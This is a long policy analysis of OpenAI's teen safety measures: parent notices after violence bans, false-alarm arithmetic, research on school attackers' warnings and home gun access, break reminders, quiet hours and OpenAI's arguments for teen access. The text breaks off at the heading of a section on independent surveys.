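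| OpenAI pauses a linked teen's account over violence | That the suspension is temporary, and how to appeal | That there is a suspension, if the new notices have reached this parent | Nothing, unless the chats also meet the test for a referral |

Fictional writing is first on OpenAI's list of exclusions, so a short story about a murder should lead to neither a ban nor a notice to a parent. The risk is higher if the story is set in the teenager's own school and the victims have the names of real classmates, because a reviewer may suspect a plan disguised as fiction. The usage policies also prohibit "underaged sexual or violent roleplay", and a teenager who writes a story by trading lines with ChatGPT could be doing something close to that. OpenAI has not said where fiction ends and roleplay begins. It is also unclear whether the July exclusions apply to the October measures. If they do not,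 ChatGPT could end a young novelist's chats for dwelling on violence, and a parent could hear of it without any ban.

Suppose a 15-year-old whose account is linked to a parent's tells ChatGPT which classmate he wants to stab and on what day. If the software flags the conversation and OpenAI judges the threat to be real, it bans him and notifies his parent. The case is also a strong candidate for a police referral because he has given a target, a method and a date.

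Suppose he names the classmate but writes that he will do it "one day". OpenAI may well ban him and still decide that the danger is not imminent. His parent is then the only person outside the company who receives a warning. It does not include the classmate's name, so the parent cannot alert the other family unless the boy admits whom he had in mind. In April OpenAI wrote that it may contact others who are "best positioned to help", but it described no procedure for warning a school or an intended victim.

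If a teenager makes the same plan on an unlinked account, OpenAI can still detect it, ban the teenager and call the police, but it has no parent to notify. This is true even if age prediction has correctly identified the user as a minor and the mother uses ChatGPT herself. If the plan falls short of the threshold for a police referral, only the teenager learns that OpenAI took it seriously. If a teenager unlinks the day before the ban, OpenAI tells the parent that the link has ended but not about the ban. OpenAI has not disclosed what share of the teenagers it bans over violence have a linked parent.

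A 14-year-old whose account is linked to a parent's might return to the subject of school shootings night after night, without threatening anyone. If ChatGPT ends several of the chats, OpenAI can pause the account. Until November, OpenAI would not have notified the parent of this. Now it notifies some parents, depending on how far it has rolled out the new notices. The teenager can appeal through a link in the suspension email, but OpenAI has not said whether the parent would learn the result. When OpenAI announced the measure in October, it did not say how many ended chats lead to a pause or how long a pause lasts. If the teenager returns and makes threats, OpenAI can still ban the account, and the parent should then receive a ban notice as well.

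## Should a company tell parents when it bans a teenager?

When a company bans a teenager over violence, telling a parent is better than telling nobody, as long as a person has checked the ban first. Unlike OpenAI, parents can talk to the teenager, remove weapons from the home and find professional help. Research on school attacks suggests that an early warning can be useful, but it also includes many parents who had a warning and did too little about it.

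### Do attackers give warning?

Most school attackers reveal their intentions beforehand. *Protecting America's Schools* (Alathari, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019), a US Secret Service study, examined 41 attacks at American schools between 2008 and 2017, each by a current or recent student who had chosen targets in advance. The researchers had enough background on 35 of the attackers to study their earlier behaviour. Of these, 27 had threatened their targets or told someone that they meant to attack, and 19 had done so in the two days before the attack.

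In 23 of the 35 cases, at least one such statement or other threatening behaviour drew no response. Some classmates thought the attacker was joking, and others were afraid or believed they had calmed the attacker down. Unlike those classmates, OpenAI has already decided that the conversation was serious by the time it bans someone.

*An evaluation of completed and averted school shootings* (Winch, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) compared 80 completed shootings with 149 that someone had stopped before anyone was hurt. After allowing for age, accomplices and motive, the odds of a plot ending in a completed attack were about 84% lower when the plotter had told someone other than the intended victims, which the paper calls "leakage". Part of this link comes from how cases enter the database, because a stopped plot is included only if someone discovers it, and people often discover plots because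 the plotter talked.

Leakage is less common among mass shooters in general. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) found it in nearly half of 170 American cases from 1966 to 2019. Leakage was associated with suicidal feelings and past counselling, so the paper suggested that it may be a cry for help.

These studies are about warnings given to people, and almost all of the attacks happened before ChatGPT existed. A ban notice adds little if a teenager would also tell a friend what they told the chatbot, but if they tell only the chatbot, the notice may be the only warning that reaches a parent.

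### What can a parent do with the warning?

The best evidence that parents can help concerns guns. In the Secret Service study, 25 of the 41 attackers used a firearm, and 19 of them got one from the home of a parent or another close relative. In about half of the firearm attacks, the gun was within easy reach or poorly secured. In four, it was in a locked safe or case, but the attacker knew or guessed the combination or knew where the keys were.

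Seventeen of the 25 attackers acquired the gun within a week of the attack, including eight on the day itself and five the day before. In many of these cases, a parent warned two weeks earlier could therefore still have moved the gun out of the house, though changing where the key is kept might not have been enough.

Nassauer (2025), in *The only friend I had was my gun*, reached a similar result with more cases. She studied 83 American shootings, from 1966 to the start of 2024, in which a current or former student fired at least partly at random at a school or college. In 47 of them the gun came from home, and in 28 the shooter had bought it legally. Two of the younger shooters wanted more powerful guns but could not easily get at them, so they used guns they could reach. Nassauer takes this as a sign that even modest obstacles may deter some attackers, but she did not compare the shooters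 with teenagers who wanted to attack and could not find a gun.

Many American parents could respond to a ban notice by locking up a gun. In the survey *Parent and Adolescent Reports of Adolescent Access to Household Firearms*, a third of the teenagers, all from homes with guns, said they could reach a loaded one in under five minutes. Telling parents helps less in countries where few homes have guns. It also helps less with knives, because a parent cannot realistically remove every knife from the kitchen. The other 16 attackers in the Secret Service study used knives, mostly taken from home.

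Parents may not act on a warning. In 15 of the 35 cases for which the Secret Service had good background information, someone had already told the attacker's parents about alarming behaviour. Some parents responded to signs of trouble by confiscating a knife or a pellet gun, setting a curfew or arranging therapy. The Secret Service studied only attacks that took place, so its figures can't be used to work out how often a warned parent prevents one, but they do show that a warning alone is sometimes not enough. Nassauer describes a father who bought two guns for his 15-year-old son, who had severe mental health problems. The boy later killed both parents and attacked his school.

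*The copycat phenomenon after two Finnish school shootings* (Lindberg, Sailas and Kaltiala-Heino, 2012) gives a better idea of how parents react, because it covers teenagers who made threats but did not carry them out. The researchers reviewed the medical files of all 77 teenagers they could find whom doctors had referred for psychiatric evaluation because they threatened a school massacre after the shootings. Parents took the threat seriously in 38 cases, dismissed or played it down in 19, and were ambivalent in 18. The files were unclear on the other two.

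So only about half of the parents were clearly convinced, even though the authorities had judged their child's threat serious enough for a psychiatric referral. A parent who gets a short message from a software company has less reason to be convinced. More than half of the teenagers opposed the evaluation or treatment, so a parent who seeks help may have to persuade the teenager to accept it.

Schools that handle threats well do more than inform the family. In threat assessment, a team that may include teachers, mental health staff and police gathers information about a student, judges how serious the threat is, and plans support and follow-up. *BTAM* (Daviess, 2026), a review of this practice, reports that students in schools with such teams were more likely to receive counselling and a parent conference, and less likely to be given a long suspension, than students in comparison schools.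 Contact with parents was only one part of the programme, so these results do not show what a message to a parent would achieve by itself.

If OpenAI bans a teenager without telling an adult, it imposes a penalty without arranging any follow-up. School suspensions can have the same weakness. Alathari and colleagues warned schools that punishment does not prevent violence and that removing a student is not always the safest choice. Ten of the 41 attacks they studied took place on the attacker's first day back after an absence, which in some cases was a suspension. Losing a chatbot account is much less serious than being removed from school, but both can leave a teenager without follow-up.

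### How many of the alarms would be false?

Very few threats end in serious injury, even among students whom a school has assessed. *Student attacks following a school threat assessment (2026)* covered 14,126 assessments in Florida. An attack followed 1,533 of them (about 11%), and a serious injury followed 38 (about one in 370). Someone had already been worried enough to report each of these students. People actually planning an attack must be far rarer among ChatGPT users in general, so even an accurate detector would produce mostly false alarms.

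An example with invented figures shows the effect. Suppose that 10 million teenagers have accounts and 100 of them are planning an attack. Software flags 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Reviewers then check every flag, dismissing 99% of the false ones and none of the correct ones.

| Stage | Real planners | Everyone else | Share who are real planners |
|---|---|---|---|
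| All accounts | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by software | 90 | about 10,000 | about 0.9% |
| Still flagged after human review | 90 | about 100 | about 47% |

The software correctly clears about 99.9% of the innocent teenagers, but there are so many of them that it still flags more than 100 for every planner it catches. If a company notified parents before human review, about 10,000 families would receive a false alarm, compared with about 100 after review. Neither the notices nor the review would help with the ten planners the software missed.

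The example assumes very good reviewers. If they dismissed only 90% of the false flags, 1,000 would remain, and about one in twelve of the teenagers still flagged would be a real planner. The proportion would be the same with the original reviewers if only ten of the 10 million were planners, because the software would catch nine of them and about 100 false flags would remain after review.

Real reviewers also underestimate some threats. School teams separate "transient" threats, which they judge not to be serious, from "substantive" ones that call for protective action. Daviess cites two large studies in which students attempted an attack in about 30% of the cases that teams had rated very serious, and in 7% to 8% of those rated transient. The ratings were therefore informative, but teams misjudged some students, or events changed after the assessment. In 2013 a Colorado student killed another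 student and himself after a school team had rated him a low-level risk. School teams can interview the student, the teachers and the family, whereas OpenAI's reviewers work mainly from what the user has typed.

This is a good reason to wait for a ban before telling parents, as long as a person has reviewed the case. If software alone can ban an account, a notice sent after the ban is no more reliable than the flag that led to it. OpenAI's current description of its process doesn't rule this out.

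The calculation also counts every flagged teenager who is not planning an attack as a mistake, which is too strict a test for a ban. A boy who threatens a classmate in anger, with no plan to act, has still broken OpenAI's rules, and his parents may well want to know. But they might read the notice as a prediction that he will attack someone. OpenAI could reduce this risk by stating in the notice that the ban is for breaking its rules and is not a finding that the teenager is planning violence.

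### Privacy

A teenager may have good reasons to keep conversations from a parent, and the case for privacy is stronger at 17 than at 13. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child advised in 2021 that parents' monitoring of a child's digital activity should be proportionate and take account of the child's growing maturity. OpenAI uses the same notice for every age from 13 to 17.

OpenAI says a notice lets parents know "something serious has happened" while respecting the teenager's privacy. This is largely convincing for violence bans, because the conversation stays private and, unlike with most teenage secrets, other people's safety may be at stake. But the notice does disclose an accusation, and a mistaken accusation of violence harms a teenager even if no one reads the chat.

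Civil-liberties lawyers worry more broadly about companies watching their users. After Tumbler Ridge, Cynthia Khoo warned about AI companies doing surveillance for the police. Telling a parent is a milder step because it does not create a police record. But ending the notices would not stop the surveillance, since OpenAI would still scan conversations to enforce its rules.

### Abusive homes

A harder objection to answer is that a violent parent who learns that a child has been banned for violence may punish the child, who may have been writing about that parent. Of the 35 attackers whose backgrounds the Secret Service could study, eight had suffered abuse or neglect at home and 14 had been exposed to serious family conflict. One 14-year-old shot his father dead and then opened fire at his former elementary school. He said his father had been angry and aggressive for the previous 24 hours.

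Linking is voluntary, but a controlling parent can insist on it, and a frightened teenager cannot unlink secretly because OpenAI tells the parent. OpenAI's help page has no exception for when the parent may be the danger, and with only one linked adult, OpenAI has no second person to tell instead.

If a teenager's conversation describes being hit or threatened at home, OpenAI could let a human reviewer hold back the notice and refer the case to a child protection service. It could also let teenagers name a second trusted adult in advance. Both steps need human review, and neither would help a teenager who has never mentioned the abuse to ChatGPT.

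### Teenagers who stop confiding

If teenagers expect a company to report them, they may say less to its chatbot or switch to one with weaker protections. They may also say less to their parents. In a study of Swedish 14-year-olds published in 2000, Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr found that parents learned about their children's lives mainly from what the children chose to tell them, and much less from their own efforts to keep track. A parent who angrily confronts a teenager over a ban notice could therefore lose more information than the notice provided.

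If Peterson and colleagues are right that leakage can be a cry for help, teenagers' silence would be a particular loss. The teenagers most likely to stay quiet because their parents might be told might be the ones who partly want someone to intervene.

However, the ban would cause some of this harm even if parents were not told, because a banned teenager loses the account and has to go elsewhere to keep using a chatbot. The added harm from telling parents falls on teenagers who have not been banned but fear that they might be. That harm should be small if they understand that sadness, anger and dark fiction will not lead to a message to their parents about violence. But OpenAI has not published its threshold for a ban, so a cautious teenager may reasonably assume that it is low.

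### Parents who know too little to act

Leaving the conversation out of the notice protects privacy but may leave a parent with too little information. Many of the Finnish parents doubted the threat they were told about even though it was specific, and a ban notice is much less specific.

OpenAI could make the notice more useful, without revealing anything the teenager wrote, by asking parents to move any firearms out of the home for now, even those in a safe. Alathari and colleagues advise anyone assessing a threat to ask whether the student can get weapons, particularly at home, but OpenAI's advice to parents on responding to a notification does not mention weapons. Moving the firearms would give parents something useful to do on the first day and would do little harm if the ban turned out to be a mistake.

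A reviewer could add a few facts, such as whether the teenager had named a target or mentioned a weapon. These details would help a parent tell a plan from an outburst, but they would also reveal more of the conversation and could make matters worse in an abusive home.

### Three designs

The objections conflict, so no design meets all of them. A company could let parents read the transcripts, tell them nothing, or notify them only of serious events, as OpenAI does.

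| Objection | Transcript access | Notice of serious events only | No notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Not met: the parent can read everything | Mostly met: the parent learns the outcome and the general reason | Met towards parents, but the company still scans chats |
| Abusive homes | Not met: the parent can read complaints about the abuse | Partly met: messages are rare, but OpenAI lists no exception for abuse | Met, but no other adult learns of the danger either |
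| Teens stop confiding | Not met: ordinary conversations are exposed too | Partly met, if teens know what triggers a notice | Mostly met, though a ban may still drive them elsewhere |
| Too little context | Met, if the parent reads the right exchange | Not met by the present notice | Not met: the parent knows nothing |
| False alarms | Partly met: the parent can check the company's judgement | Depends on human review | Met for parents, but the teen may still be wrongly banned |

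Giving parents access to transcripts is the best design for a parent facing a real plot, but it is the worst for almost everyone else. In the invented example, all 10 million teenagers would lose their privacy to help parents catch 100 planners, and a parent would still have to find the relevant exchange among months of homework questions. A company could instead show parents only the conversation that led to the ban. That would expose far fewer teenagers, but it would not protect those whose parents are violent.

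The simplest policy is to tell parents nothing, which avoids every harm that a notice can cause. A company could still call the police about an imminent threat. But when a threat was serious enough for a ban but not for a call to the police, the company would not tell the adults who live with the teenager and who may own a gun.

Telling parents about serious events is the best of the three because it covers that gap while revealing little about most teenagers. OpenAI's version would be easier to defend if the company committed to human review of every ban that leads to a notice, gave reviewers a way to protect teenagers from dangerous parents, and told parents what to do about weapons.

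## Do break reminders and quiet hours reduce how much teenagers use ChatGPT?

Quiet hours stop a teenager from using a linked account at times a parent chooses. They reduce total use only if the teenager does not make up the time later or on another chatbot. Break reminders probably have a much smaller effect, because the user can dismiss them. The most relevant evidence comes from social media. A default time prompt on TikTok reduced teenagers' use by about a minute and a half a day. British families who tried an overnight curfew found it easier to keep than other restrictions.

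### How break reminders work

OpenAI introduced break reminders for users of all ages on 4 August 2025. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says they would appear during long sessions and shows a sample pop-up, which reads, "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" Below the text are two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". Neither button is labelled as a way to end the session. OpenAI did not say how long a session had to last to trigger a reminder, and it said it would keep adjusting the timing.

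In its July 2026 post, OpenAI promised teenagers "more frequent" reminders but didn't say what would trigger them. A month later, CNN reported that ChatGPT for Teens would show a reminder to users who had been active for 90 minutes within a three-hour window. OpenAI left this figure out of its launch post, so it is unclear whether the trigger already applied in July or came with the August launch. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT for Teens*, mentions only reminders that "may encourage breaks" and make clear that ChatGPT is an AI tool. Some laws now require such reminders.

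A three-hour window improves on a simple session timer because a short pause does not reset the count. A teenager who chats for 50 minutes, stops for dinner and returns for another 40 has reached the threshold. But the trigger measures how concentrated the use is rather than the day's total, so it misses heavy use spread evenly through the day. If the window is rolling, a teenager could use ChatGPT for 29 minutes in every hour from seven in the morning until ten at night without seeing a reminder. Any three hours would contain 87 minutes of use, although the day's total would be seven and a quarter hours. Few teenagers would behave so regularly.

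OpenAI has also not explained what counts as being active, such as whether reading a long answer counts or only sending messages does. It has not said how soon a second reminder follows if the teenager dismisses the first.

### How quiet hours work

OpenAI called quiet hours "blackout hours" when it previewed its parental controls in *Building towards age prediction*. They are off by default until a parent sets them, and they also block ChatGPT Work.

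OpenAI's help page at first limited parents to one window of quiet hours at a time, but a later version of the page allows several. Parents can change some other controls by asking ChatGPT, but they have to manage quiet hours in the settings menu. The page describes no way for a teenager to request an extra half-hour, so a family that needs an exception has to change the schedule. It also doesn't explain whether parents can set different hours for weekends.

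CNN reported in August that teens or parents could set quiet hours. But OpenAI's launch post mentions only parents with linked accounts, and its help pages list quiet hours among the settings that a teenager can see but not change. CNN may have confused quiet hours with study hours, which teens or parents can set.

A teenager who objects to the schedule can end it by unlinking the accounts, though OpenAI would tell the parent. The teenager may also be able to use ChatGPT without logging in, or switch to another chatbot. Quiet hours therefore firmly block only one account, and any wider limit on chatbot use depends on the family's agreement.

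Quiet hours work only if a parent turns them on. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Common Sense Media's Robbie Torney and Jenny Radesky argued at the August launch that parental controls do not help most families, because people do not understand or adopt them. They based this mainly on experience with social media. Break reminders need no action from a parent, but they leave the teenager to decide whether to take a break.

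### A school-day example

A 15-year-old might use ChatGPT for homework from 8:30 to 9:45 in the evening and chat with it again from 10:30 to 11:30, for a total of two hours and 15 minutes.

With reminders alone, she has used 75 minutes by the time she finishes her homework. She reaches 90 minutes at 10:45, when the reminder should appear. If she stops, she uses 45 minutes less than usual. If she presses "Keep chatting", she can continue until 11:30 or all night.

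If a parent sets quiet hours from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., the teenager can still finish her homework but cannot return to ChatGPT at 10:30. Her use falls by an hour unless she moves the later chat to the afternoon. She sees no break reminder that evening because she stops after 75 minutes.

Comparing the longest use each arrangement would permit makes the difference clearer. In the table, the school day runs from 8:30 a.m. to 3:30 p.m.

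| Arrangement | Longest possible use in 24 hours |
|---|---|
| Break reminders only | 24 hours, with prompts |
| Quiet hours from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. | 15 hours |
| Quiet hours overnight and during school | 8 hours |
| A one-hour daily allowance, which OpenAI does not list | 1 hour |

A parent could approximate a daily allowance by blocking ChatGPT for all but one hour of the day, say seven to eight in the evening. But the teenager would then have to wait until seven even for homework she could have done at four, whereas an allowance would let her choose when to use her hour.

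Quiet hours also block every use of ChatGPT, including work on an essay due the next morning as well as idle conversation. They may sometimes block a search for help. A distressed teenager who cannot open ChatGPT at two in the morning might go to sleep, call a friend or try another chatbot, and OpenAI could not detect a crisis in a conversation elsewhere.

### Do dismissible prompts work?

Prompts can reduce use among adults who want to cut down. Mertens, Brockmeier and colleagues (2026) tested an app called Wellspent in a three-week randomised trial, reported in *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App*. The 70 participants were iPhone users with an average age of 26. Half received the app's prompts in the second week and could choose whether to keep them in the third, while the control group used their phones as usual.

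People in the first group each chose the social media apps that caused them trouble and set their own limits. When they exceeded a limit, they had to dismiss a full-screen message before continuing. The group spent about 29 minutes less per day on their most problematic app than the control group. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 16 to 43 minutes, so the reduction is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

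ChatGPT's reminders may be less effective than Wellspent's, because Wellspent users had chosen the limit, the tone of the message and something else to do instead, and could set the prompt to return every few minutes. A teenager on ChatGPT gets a reminder whose design and timing OpenAI chose, and may not want to cut down. The trial was also small and short, with a target of 108 participants. Everyone knew which group they were in, and the paper lists the company behind the app as an affiliation.

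An earlier experiment with students supports the same conclusion. In *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020), researchers logged 58 university students' Facebook use for six weeks and changed the site for them during the middle two. One group saw reminders of what they had meant to do on the site, another had the newsfeed removed, and a control group got only a white background.

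Students who saw goal reminders spent less time on Facebook each day and visited it less often than before. They still visited less often after the reminders stopped, which suggests some of the effect lasted. Removing the newsfeed made visits shorter. But many students found the goal reminders annoying, and the median participant spent only about 21 minutes a day on the site over the whole study. The reminders also reminded students of their own purpose, whereas ChatGPT's pop-up only suggests a break.

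Evidence from teenagers is much less encouraging. In March 2023 TikTok introduced a default limit of 60 minutes a day for minors, which users could easily bypass or disable. In the company's internal test, average use fell from 108.5 to 107 minutes a day, or about 1.4%, according to Associated Press' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. The figures come from Kentucky's 2024 lawsuit against TikTok, parts of which became public because the state redacted them badly.

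The lawsuit alleges that TikTok judged the tool's success partly by public trust gained through media coverage, and didn't count a reduction in teenagers' screen time as a measure of success. It also alleges that TikTok planned to reconsider the design if the tool reduced teenagers' use by more than 10%. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) quotes a project manager who wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." TikTok also showed videos encouraging users to take a break, which one executive called useful as a talking point with policymakers but "not altogether effective".

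TikTok responded that the complaint quoted outdated documents misleadingly and out of context. The news reports do not give the number of teenagers in the test or how long it lasted. An average can also hide a larger effect on a few people. Still, this is the closest comparison for OpenAI's reminders, because TikTok gave a default prompt to ordinary teenagers who had not asked for one.

The gap between 29 minutes and a minute and a half probably has several causes. The people in the Wellspent trial were older, had volunteered for the tool and had set their own limits, so the two results cannot show which difference mattered most. Still, they suggest that OpenAI's reminders might work better if teenagers chose the threshold themselves.

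ChatGPT also differs from TikTok in ways that could make a break reminder more or less effective. A homework session has a natural end, and a teenager who has nearly finished an assignment has good reason to ignore the reminder. A personal conversation, like a video feed, may have no obvious end. *Can't Stop* (2026), a paper on short-form video, reports that changes within an app work better against endless scrolling than tools on the phone itself. OpenAI could try a comparable change, such as having ChatGPT stop offering to continue once it has answered the question.

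### Do enforced limits work?

The closest evidence on quiet hours comes from a pilot commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (2026) describes how 309 families with children aged 13 to 17 each tried one of three restrictions on social media for a month: 15 minutes per app per day, no access from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m., or removing chosen apps completely. Researchers interviewed the teenagers and their parents before and after.

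The overnight curfew was the easiest to keep, and families most consistently reported better sleep with it, according to eMarketer's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs*. Families followed the 15-minute limit least closely, and many considered it impractical because it cut off conversations with friends. Those who removed the apps reported the largest gains in focus and family time but also the most social and emotional difficulty. Many families kept the curfew after the trial ended, according to ICTbusiness' *UK Teens See Wellbeing Benefits from Social Media Restrictions*.

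This modestly supports OpenAI's choice of a schedule over a daily allowance. A schedule is easy to understand, and a family can connect it to bedtime. But a 15-minute allowance is very strict, so its failure is weak evidence about how an allowance of an hour or two would work. The social harm may also be smaller for ChatGPT, since a teenager who loses it overnight does not drop out of a group chat with friends.

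DSIT describes the evidence as indicative and qualitative. It comes from interviews with families, who may be inclined to say the curfew helped after a month of effort, so it gives no reliable estimate of how much a curfew reduces use or lengthens sleep. The curfew also covered social media, while quiet hours apply only to ChatGPT. A teenager who can't use ChatGPT after 10 p.m. but still has their phone can open TikTok and may sleep no better.

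Strict limits can also provoke resistance. Mertens and colleagues note that app-blocking tools can undermine users' sense of control and lead them to stop using the tools. A parent who imposes quiet hours without discussion risks the same reaction, and the teenager can unlink their account. The British government has been cautious with older teenagers. In July 2026 it announced a six-hour social media curfew from midnight for 16- and 17-year-olds but made it voluntary, according to ABC News' *UK unveils plans for social media curfew for older teens* (2026).

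### Does less time mean better wellbeing?

Spending less time on an app does not necessarily make its use less problematic. In the Wellspent trial, time on the app fell, but the main outcome, problematic social media use, did not improve significantly. Problematic use here means compulsive use that interferes with daily life. Participants did rate their smartphone use in general as less problematic, but the researchers measured this with a single question that was not among the outcomes they had registered in advance.

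*Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well-being outcomes*, a companion paper on the same trial, found that the prompts had no significant effect on overall wellbeing, mood or stress. But stress fell among people who began with high levels of problematic smartphone use, so prompts may help a minority whose use is already causing trouble. With 70 people, the trial could easily have missed a small benefit for everyone else.

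Time spent is also a crude measure of how a chatbot affects a teenager. An hour and a half of revising chemistry triggers the same reminder as confiding in ChatGPT instead of a friend for that long. Research on heavy chatbot use suggests that the type of use could matter, but cause and effect are hard to separate in it.

The largest experiment of this kind involved adults. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Cathy Fang and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different kinds of conversation for four weeks. Those who used the chatbot more each day reported more loneliness, more emotional dependence on it and less socialising with other people.

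That link does not show that heavy use made participants lonely. The researchers randomised the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how long to spend, and people who were already lonely may have talked to it more. To test the effect of time, researchers would have to assign some people to use the chatbot less.

A study of Chinese adolescents found some support for this reverse explanation. In *AI Technology panic—is AI Dependence Bad for Mental Health?* (2024), Shunsen Huang and colleagues surveyed 3,843 young people, averaging about 13 years old, twice. The share who met the study's criteria for dependence on AI rose from 17% to 24%. Mental health problems in the first survey predicted dependence in the second, but dependence did not predict later mental health problems.

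Following the same people over time gives better evidence than a single survey, but it cannot rule out other causes, such as trouble at home that affects both. The study also covered AI in general, and chatbots have changed since. If its result holds for ChatGPT, heavy use would sometimes be a sign that a teenager is already struggling. A break reminder could interrupt that teenager's session, but it would not address the reason for the heavy use.

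It is also unclear how many teenagers use ChatGPT heavily enough to see a reminder. CNN cited a December 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which nearly a third of American teenagers said they used AI chatbots daily. Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) cited a Common Sense Media survey in which nearly three-quarters said they had used AI for companionship. Both surveys describe how common chatbot use is, but daily users include teenagers who ask only one question a day.

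### What has OpenAI measured?

OpenAI gave no results for its break reminders in the July 2026 post, the August 2025 launch post or its help pages. ChatGPT has had the reminders since that launch, so OpenAI should be able to tell how often users dismiss them and how long they keep using ChatGPT afterwards. It could also have compared teenagers' use before and after it made their reminders more frequent.

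When OpenAI introduced the reminders, it wrote that it did not judge success by time spent, and that less time in ChatGPT was often a sign that the product had worked. It said it did pay attention to whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly. A reminder could shorten a session without affecting those figures, because a teenager who stops at ten o'clock and returns the next day still counts as a daily user, so OpenAI would need to look at time spent to know whether the reminders work.

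The most convincing test would be to show the reminders to a random half of teenage accounts that reach the threshold and compare how long the two groups use ChatGPT that evening and over the following weeks. To learn whether the teenagers were better off, OpenAI would also need to ask some of them about sleep, loneliness and time with friends. It promised in August to "measure and publish what we are learning" about teenagers' use of ChatGPT, but it did not commit to publishing results for the reminders or for quiet hours.

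## What is OpenAI's case for teen access, and how strong is it?

OpenAI argues that teenagers need to use AI before they turn 18 because it will shape their adult lives, and that age-appropriate protections make this acceptable. The claim about preparation is plausible, but it more directly supports teaching teenagers about AI than giving each of them a ChatGPT account. The claim about protections depends on how well they work, and OpenAI offered no measurements of that when it made the argument in July 2026.

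### The argument in steps

Most of the reasoning is in the opening paragraph of the July post. Set out as premises and a conclusion, it runs:

1. AI will heavily shape the future of today's teenagers.
2. Most teenagers on ChatGPT already use it for worthwhile purposes.
3. Keeping teenagers off AI until adulthood would leave them less prepared, as keeping an earlier generation off the internet or search engines would have done.
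4. Protections for teenagers can make access safe enough.
5. Therefore, teenagers should have access to AI, with those protections.

OpenAI wrote that access "must be paired with protections designed specifically for teens", so its conclusion follows only if companies can provide those protections. That is the fourth premise, which OpenAI did not state outright.

The company also listed four commitments that guide its work on teenagers:

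- to put their safety first, even when this may conflict with other goals;
- to encourage real-world support in times of need;
- to treat teens as teens;
- to be transparent by setting clear expectations.

Ann O'Leary, the OpenAI vice president who wrote to the Canadian government about Tumbler Ridge, said at the August launch of ChatGPT for Teens that the third of these meant neither talking down to teenagers nor exposing them to unsuitable material (Ortutay, 2026, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*). In August OpenAI also reworded the commitment to transparency as being open about how its systems "should behave". It could keep that promise by publishing its rules, without reporting how often ChatGPT follows them.

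Few people dispute that AI will matter to teenagers' futures. James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, said in the announcement of its Youth AI Safety Institute that AI is already reshaping childhood and adolescence (Common Sense Media, 2026). But he concluded from this that society needs evidence of safety before it makes decisions about children's futures.

### What "nearly 9 in 10" measures

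As evidence of worthwhile use, OpenAI reported that nearly 9 in 10 of ChatGPT's teenage users turn to it for learning, information, building skills or productivity in a single week. The figure seems to count any teenager who does one of these things at least once that week, so it measures how many teenagers use ChatGPT for something worthwhile, but not how much of their use is worthwhile. A girl who asks one chemistry question on Monday and confides in ChatGPT every evening would count the same as a girl who only studies with it.

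The share of teenagers who have used ChatGPT for learning doesn't show how much of their use is for learning. Suppose ten teenagers each send 50 messages in a week. Nine of them send five messages about schoolwork and 45 for company, and the tenth sends all 50 for company. Nine in ten have used ChatGPT for learning, but only 9% of the messages were about learning. If the nine had sent all their messages about schoolwork, the headline figure would still be nine in ten, but the share of messages about learning would be 90%.

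The categories are also broad. "Information" could include a question about photosynthesis or one about hiding an eating disorder. Ortutay recalled 2025 research in which a watchdog group posed as 13-year-olds and got ChatGPT to explain how to conceal an eating disorder and how to get drunk. OpenAI did not define its categories in the July post, so it is unclear whether they include such requests. It also did not say what the remaining one in ten were doing.

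OpenAI publishes more informative figures about its users in general. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reported OpenAI's breakdown of requests by type. Practical advice is now the largest category, at 28.1%, and coding help makes up 4.6%. A similar breakdown for teenagers, by both messages and time, would be a much better test of the claim that they mostly use ChatGPT well.

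In August, OpenAI made a narrower claim, that most teens on ChatGPT use it for homework and help with their studies, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI builds dedicated ChatGPT experience for teens with parental controls* (2026). That at least identifies one purpose, but it is still only a measure of how many teens use ChatGPT this way.

### OpenAI's first report on teen use

On 7 October OpenAI released its first figures on how long teenagers spend on ChatGPT, alongside the post OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*. A Reuters story, Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), gave the main results:

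- Teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average.
- Fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without stopping.
- In nearly half of the teen conversations in which a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes.
- Users with access to ChatGPT for Teens sent more messages about education and used tools such as Study Mode.

The average suggests that most teen users don't spend their evenings with a chatbot, but it could hide a small group of very heavy users. If 2% of teenagers used ChatGPT for three hours every day, they would add 3.6 minutes to the average, or about a quarter of a 15-minute total. The true share may be much lower, because it is unclear over what period OpenAI counted the three-hour sessions. Even so, 2% is 20,000 people for every million teen users.

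Time spent on ChatGPT is also a poor guide to what a teenager talked about. A teenager can describe suicidal thoughts in five minutes, and a bad answer could do serious harm in less time.

The result for break reminders is the first OpenAI has given, and it has no comparison group. Some of those chats would have ended within five minutes anyway, especially if the teenager had already been using ChatGPT for an hour and a half. If 40% would have ended without a reminder, for example, the reminder would have made a difference in fewer than one chat in ten. In the other half, the teenager carried on.

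The increase in messages about education is also hard to interpret. ChatGPT for Teens launched around the start of the American school year, when students would send more homework questions anyway. OpenAI introduced the features gradually, so it could have compared teenagers who had them with teenagers who were still waiting, but the Reuters story does not make clear whether it did. The increase is also good news only if students are learning from the answers and not copying them.

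### What independent surveys found

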